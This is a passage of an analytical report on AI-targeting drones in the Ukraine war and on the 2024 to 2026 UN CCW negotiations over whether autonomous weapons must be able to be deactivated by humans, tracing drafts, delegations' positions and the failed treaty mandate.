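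Much of this account relies on statements by Ukrainian officials and experts. They showed reporters two similar drones containing Nvidia minicomputers, but the wreck of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's report. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that Nvidia confirmed the make of the module. A computer and a missing antenna show that nobody was flying the drone by radio, but not that it chose its own target. For that, the investigators relied on recovered code, which listed the kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

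Ukraine has also tested such weapons. In July 2026, just after the president dismissed him as defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov said that a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection had taken part in strikes in occupied Crimea but was not in mass production (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*).

The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy describes a more extreme trial, in which ten drones with no link to a person reportedly searched for and killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts his claim, which Ukraine's government has not confirmed. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." If the account is accurate, the users had limited the area in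 advance, but apparently not the targets within it.

The Hornet is harder to classify because accounts of its autonomy differ. Trench Art describes Hornets autonomously hunting supply trucks up to 100 miles behind the front, and Janes lists a system that autonomously detects, tracks and engages targets. But Ukrainians told Chivers in 2025 that Schmidt's engineers had not programmed their weapons for full autonomy. A pilot may approve a strike on a truck that the software has highlighted, or the software may decide alone when the link is down. Which of these is true matters more than the details of a ten-drone trial, because more than 10,000 Hornets were launched in three months.

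### Eleven seconds or fifty kilometres

For example, a drone flying at 100 km/h, roughly the Hornet's advertised cruising speed, would fly for about 11 more seconds if it lost its link 300 metres from a target its pilot had locked on to. If it searched without a link for 30 minutes, it would cover 50 kilometres.

Someone walking at 5 km/h covers 15 metres in those 11 seconds, so a passer-by could still walk into the blast. But the pilot looked at the target moments earlier, and would have to notice the passer-by and react almost at once, so an override would save a life only occasionally.

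In 30 minutes the same person can walk 2.5 kilometres. If the drone's camera covers a strip 200 metres wide, the drone inspects 10 square kilometres, and its user may have last checked that ground half an hour earlier. More importantly, nobody has looked at the particular truck the software selects. An override is therefore a person's only chance to reject a searching drone's target, whereas with a locked target it is a second chance.

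Longer lock-on distances narrow this difference. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 14 seconds to reach a target from 400 metres and 72 seconds from 2,000 metres. In 72 seconds, a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 1.2 kilometres, so a school bus that was outside the camera's view at lock-on could be next to the target when the drone arrives.

### The case against a mandatory link

If drones had to abort whenever they lost contact, an enemy could protect a tank from them by putting a strong enough jammer on it. In April 2025, two Bumblebee drones hit a Russian armoured vehicle that was carrying a jammer and thick anti-drone protection. The vehicle survived the first hit and stopped after the second. A strict abort rule might have kept both drones from reaching it.

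A radio link has other military disadvantages. Anyone with direction-finding equipment can locate a transmitter, and perhaps the pilot beside it. The drone's video signal can also warn people that it is coming. Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, notes that the AI-equipped Molniyas may evade conventional drone detectors, which helps the attacker but also deprives civilians of a warning. An enemy who can imitate the link might also send the drone a false order to abort or change course, though good encryption makes this difficult.

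Fibre-optic control solves much of this problem over short distances. The drone unreels a thin cable that carries commands and video, so there is no radio link to jam or trace, and the pilot can override the drone until impact. Both armies have adopted the method. ISW's *Russia's quest to intensify the theater-wide battlefield air interdiction campaign* describes Russian use against Ukrainian supply routes, and the pilot who complained to Euromaidan Press about AI targeting expected fibre-optic drones to become more common. But the cable adds weight and limits the drone's range, so a Hornet couldn't tow one for 200 kilometres. The cable can also snag or break, so designers must decide what the drone does if it snaps.

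Timers and area limits, which SIPRI and the ICRC recommended, also work without a link. Timers are more robust because jamming doesn't affect a clock. An area limit works only if the drone can determine its position, which a drone that relies on satellite navigation may be unable to do when an enemy is jamming or faking the signals. Terrain matching helps, but it can fail in fog or over ground that shelling has changed. Even a very small search area can be unsafe, as with the Zaporizhzhia drone, whose area was apparently a petrol station in a city.

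A safe default on link loss could depend on whether the drone has locked on to a target. A drone that lost contact before locking on would turn back or ditch somewhere harmless, while one that had already locked on would continue. This would have allowed the strike at Borysivka, and it would prevent jamming from causing a drone to start choosing its own targets. The enemy could still prevent a strike by jamming the drone before it locked on, but that gets harder as lock-on distances increase. In open air, a jammer needs 25 times the power to produce the same noise at 2,000 metres as at 400.

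That makes the rule easier for armies to accept, but it also lengthens the final flight, when nobody can stop the drone. A drone that ditches with a live charge may also hurt whoever finds it, unless it can make itself harmless. And the rule does nothing about a weapon like the Molniya, which has no link.

### What Ukrainians say about the human role

According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine says that it fields no systems that select and engage targets without human involvement, and it prohibits AI in the final stage of interception. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans. This version is more plausible, because Ukraine uses AI for terminal guidance every day. The article adds that officials have been discussing looser rules with defence companies. According to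 CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukraine also has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, so it isn't clear exactly what the ban covers.

While still minister, Fedorov wanted to go further. In an interview for Kramer's *Enter the killer robots*, published in May 2026, he called autonomous weapons "the new nuclear weapons" and said that countries with them would be protected. Aides added that the technology was mostly for identifying military equipment, not soldiers. In October 2026, Kakissis reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year.

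Some of the people who fly and build the drones are more cautious. "We need to leave the final judgment to the human being," a Bumblebee test pilot told Chivers. Nazar Bigun, who co-founded NORDA Dynamics and writes its terminal-attack software, said "I think we created the monster," but he kept building it because Ukraine was fighting for survival. I suspect most of them are sincere, but the war puts pressure on them to set their doubts aside.

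### Strikes on the wrong target

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a drone in Ukraine that lost its link and then hit the wrong target. The drone in Zaporizhzhia never had a link. According to The Insider, it failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached its target. A pilot with live video might have steered around the building. But an override protects civilians only if the person using it wants to spare them, and whoever sent this drone had chosen to attack a petrol station in a city.

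The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare. A drone without a link sends back no video, and Small Wars Journal points out that this can leave investigators with few records of what happened. Even at Borysivka, where a second drone filmed the strike, it was unclear whether anyone inside the building had been hurt.

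## The deactivation clause in the Geneva talks, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 the parties to the CCW gave the GGE three years to formulate "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the result would be a treaty, a political declaration or nothing at all. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, organised the work around a rolling text, a draft he revised between rounds of talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* dates early versions to 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025. By the end of 2025 the draft listed measures for keeping autonomous weapons under human control, including one on deactivation.

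### "And/or"

Under the 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. The words "and/or" make a human override optional. A radar-hunting drone would comply if it had either a radio link for deactivating it or a timer that triggered one of these mechanisms, and would fall short only if it had neither.

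Even the first half of the clause doesn't clearly require a person, because another machine could send the order to deactivate. The clause gives no figure for "timely" and no time limit for the self-destruct mechanisms, whereas the CCW's landmine protocol sets limits of 30 and 120 days for scattered mines. A drone that lay in a field for a year before its battery died would arguably satisfy the December text.

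A timer still works when jamming cuts the radio link, which is a reasonable argument for letting states choose between a timer and remote deactivation. But it is a better argument for requiring both, because a person could then stop the weapon while the link works, and the timer would stop it if the link is lost. Requiring both would rule out weapons with no receiver, such as the Molniya drones found in Zaporizhzhia, so a state that wants such weapons has a good reason to insist on the word "or".

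The clause was also weak because of its verb. The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects an attacker cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It described context-appropriate human judgement and control as "needed". But states only "should" ensure this control, through measures that included:

- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
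- limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements;
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention;
- deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism;
- a defined perimeter, and use against military objects only.

Restricting a weapon before activation came closest to being backed by a prohibition, since that is how an attacker usually limits its effects. A single "should" applied to both a person's ability to stop the weapon and the weapon's ability to stop itself.

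### The final week

In den Bosch issued another version on 5 June 2026 and included it in a draft final report on 7 July. He recounted this history when the last session opened on 31 August, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript.

The July draft still covered deactivation. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the GGE on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty listed "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon among the components of paragraph 36. She was summarising, but "or neutralize" suggests that a self-neutralizing mechanism was still an alternative. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the July draft no longer included the last item on the December list, which restricted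 the weapons to targets that are military by nature.

In March, a Pakistani diplomat reminded delegates that the group was still meeting at one or two in the morning on the last night of its 2023 session. "We ended up deleting almost everything from the report," he said, according to the United Nations transcript, and he asked the chair to avoid a repeat.

On the morning of 3 September, In den Bosch circulated a revised draft. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. The deactivation clause raises the same problem for anyone who accepts the ICRC's reading of Article 57. "Should" understates the law if attackers are already required to be able to cancel an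 attack; otherwise, it is a new recommendation.

Switzerland called the revised draft a minimum and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. South Korea's delegate said the group had already reached its destination. In den Bosch moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening.

The group adopted its report by consensus after stopping the clock on Friday 4 September, which is the official date. By then it was early on Saturday. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version:

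- removes references to the design and development of the weapons;
- refers only to IHL, where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole;
- drops ethical considerations;
- drops predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text, but does not say which states sought each cut. Austria complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

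### What happened to the clause

It is still unconfirmed whether the adopted report, listed by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, contains the deactivation clause. The parties announced their agreement before publishing the text, as Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted at the time, and delegates and campaigners later gave differing accounts of whether the clause was included.

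Human Rights Watch does not list deactivation among the cuts. A week later, governments discussed the report at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. France listed several elements missing from the report but did not include deactivation. Italy said the report still contained measures that put human judgement and control into practice.

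But the elements France regretted losing included the limit on a weapon changing its own mission parameters, which came directly before deactivation in the December draft. That limit was still in the text on the last evening, when Türkiye referred to it as paragraph 36D. Panama also regretted the loss of measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. The group therefore seems to have cut or weakened at least one neighbouring item in the last few hours, and it may have cut deactivation too.

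If the clause did survive, the other cuts weakened it. A radio receiver and a self-destruct timer are design features, which no commander can add to a drone in flight. A rule that applies only to use can forbid an army to launch a drone without them, but it cannot require a manufacturer to fit them. The removal of references to predictability and reliability also matters, because people who argue that an override is unnecessary rely on planners knowing beforehand what the weapon will do. The report still requires that a weapon's use and anticipated effects can be understood, as In den Bosch told governments a week later.

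The group apparently also changed its central phrase from "human judgement and control", in the December draft, to "control and human judgment", which the American and Turkish delegates both used in September. In the new order, "human" need not apply to "control". Docherty had urged the group to attach the word to both. Italy's delegate added that the human element could be exercised "directly or indirectly". If indirect control is enough, an officer who sets a search area and a time limit may have exercised it, even if no one can call the weapon back. France and Human Rights Watch nevertheless both read the report as affirming human control, so the change in order may mean less than it seems.

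Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. This interpretation is compatible with an override, since a crew can let a drone fly and search by itself while keeping the ability to shut it down. It is also compatible with a drone that nobody supervises. Türkiye added that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the treaty duty to cancel attacks, and that accepting the report did not mean accepting its rules as customary law.

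In den Bosch recorded another understanding that evening, that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, not on its purpose or primary function. Ukraine's Hornet would therefore be covered if its software can select targets alone, even if pilots normally approve each strike. However, the text does not seem to cover a weapon when its users have picked out the specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation. If so, an army could send a drone after a column of trucks that its operator had seen, and let it choose which truck to hit, without any deactivation clause applying. The clause would apply if the order was to attack any truck in a district.

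### Russia and the United States

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that IHL already applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that he saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He said the weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm. He called human control important for compliance, but said states themselves should decide on its "specific forms and methods".

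This allows a state to choose deactivation as its form of control, or to choose something else. But almost any weapon can pass such a test. On a generous view, even whoever programmed the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia exercised a form of human control, though nobody could have stopped the drones after launch. Austria warned at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law.

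Another problem with the claim that existing law is sufficient is that governments disagree about what it requires, specifically whether the duty to cancel an attack presupposes a means of doing so. In March, Belgium's delegate made a practical version of this argument, saying that commanders needed a clear framework because they would be held accountable if something went wrong.

The United States also opposes a new treaty, but its objection to the text was more technical. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that American delegations have consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". On 3 September the American delegate asked for the text to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly anything that was not a legal principle. Washington would probably not consider an override requirement a legal principle, in which case the text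 could at most recommend an override.

The Pentagon's policy already calls for the ability to deactivate weapons that behave in unintended ways, so the United States seems to object to a general rule on deactivation rather than to deactivation itself. Afterwards its delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as "critical advances", but asked for more time on how existing law applies and on when states should review modified weapons.

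### Who asked for an override

Most of the states and organisations that wanted a treaty asked for human control without specifying its form. Docherty of Human Rights Watch was the most specific. She named deactivation as part of human control and urged states to keep it in the draft. But she was defending the existing draft, which a self-neutralizing mechanism would probably have satisfied, so she was not demanding a separate human override.

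In its August paper, the ICRC urged states to keep paragraphs 36(a) to (d) because they gave practical guidance on human control. Paragraph 36(d) probably covered deactivation, because that was the fourth item in Docherty's summary, but the ICRC did not mention deactivation by name. The paper was less specific than the ICRC's 2021 position, which called for timely intervention and deactivation.

It concentrated instead on adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and restoring the restriction to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank does not change in this way, so the restriction would prevent some of the mistakes that an override is meant to catch, but it would not protect civilians near the tank.

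On 25 August, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC jointly appealed to states to move towards negotiating a binding treaty. In the passage that the ICRC quotes, they spoke of setting limits before the weapons "proliferated beyond control", but did not ask for an override. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, likewise focused that month on starting negotiations. Austria told the September meeting that humans "must always remain in control". That could mean a live override, but Austria did not specify one.

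The General Assembly has also supported the process. Perrin (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*, reports that its December 2024 resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The resolution mentioned the possibility of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others. In 2025, 156 states supported a text that called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). These votes show wide support for new rules, but not specifically for a requirement that humans be able to deactivate the weapons.

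Support for negotiations grew quickly among the states in Geneva. In September 2025, 42 of them said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. Those 70 made up about 55% of the parties, but under the consensus rule a majority could not impose its view.

### The Review Conference

The parties were to decide what to do with the GGE's report at the Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026. The GGE had recommended that they endorse the elements and settle the group's future work by consensus, but it had not recommended negotiations.

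Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama had asked for a negotiating mandate in September. France was willing to accept something else if the others could not agree. India wanted the group to continue deliberating, and the United States wanted a mandate of several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. Panama saw little value in repeating discussions, and proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days a year if its next mandate was like the last one.

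Some supporters of a treaty considered negotiating it in a forum where a single state could not block them. Governments had already banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. Russia called discussions in other forums counterproductive, and India and South Korea also opposed a second process. South Africa wanted a treaty but also argued against leaving the CCW, because leaving could deepen divisions. A treaty without the main military powers might be stricter, but it would not bind the states most likely to build these weapons.

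By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules (*'Killer robots'*, The News International, 2026). The talks ran a day past their scheduled end on Friday 20 November and finished without a mandate to negotiate. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes this to Russia.

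The parties agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 instead of negotiating a protocol, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*. A mandate to negotiate would have committed them to working towards a binding text, whereas elaborating only requires them to continue drafting. They also missed a deadline that Guterres had set. A diplomat from a country that favours new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

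Drafting continues, so "should" could still become "must", and "and/or" could become "and". But 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the parties left it to the GGE to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. The GGE works by consensus, so Russia or any other party can block that recommendation too.
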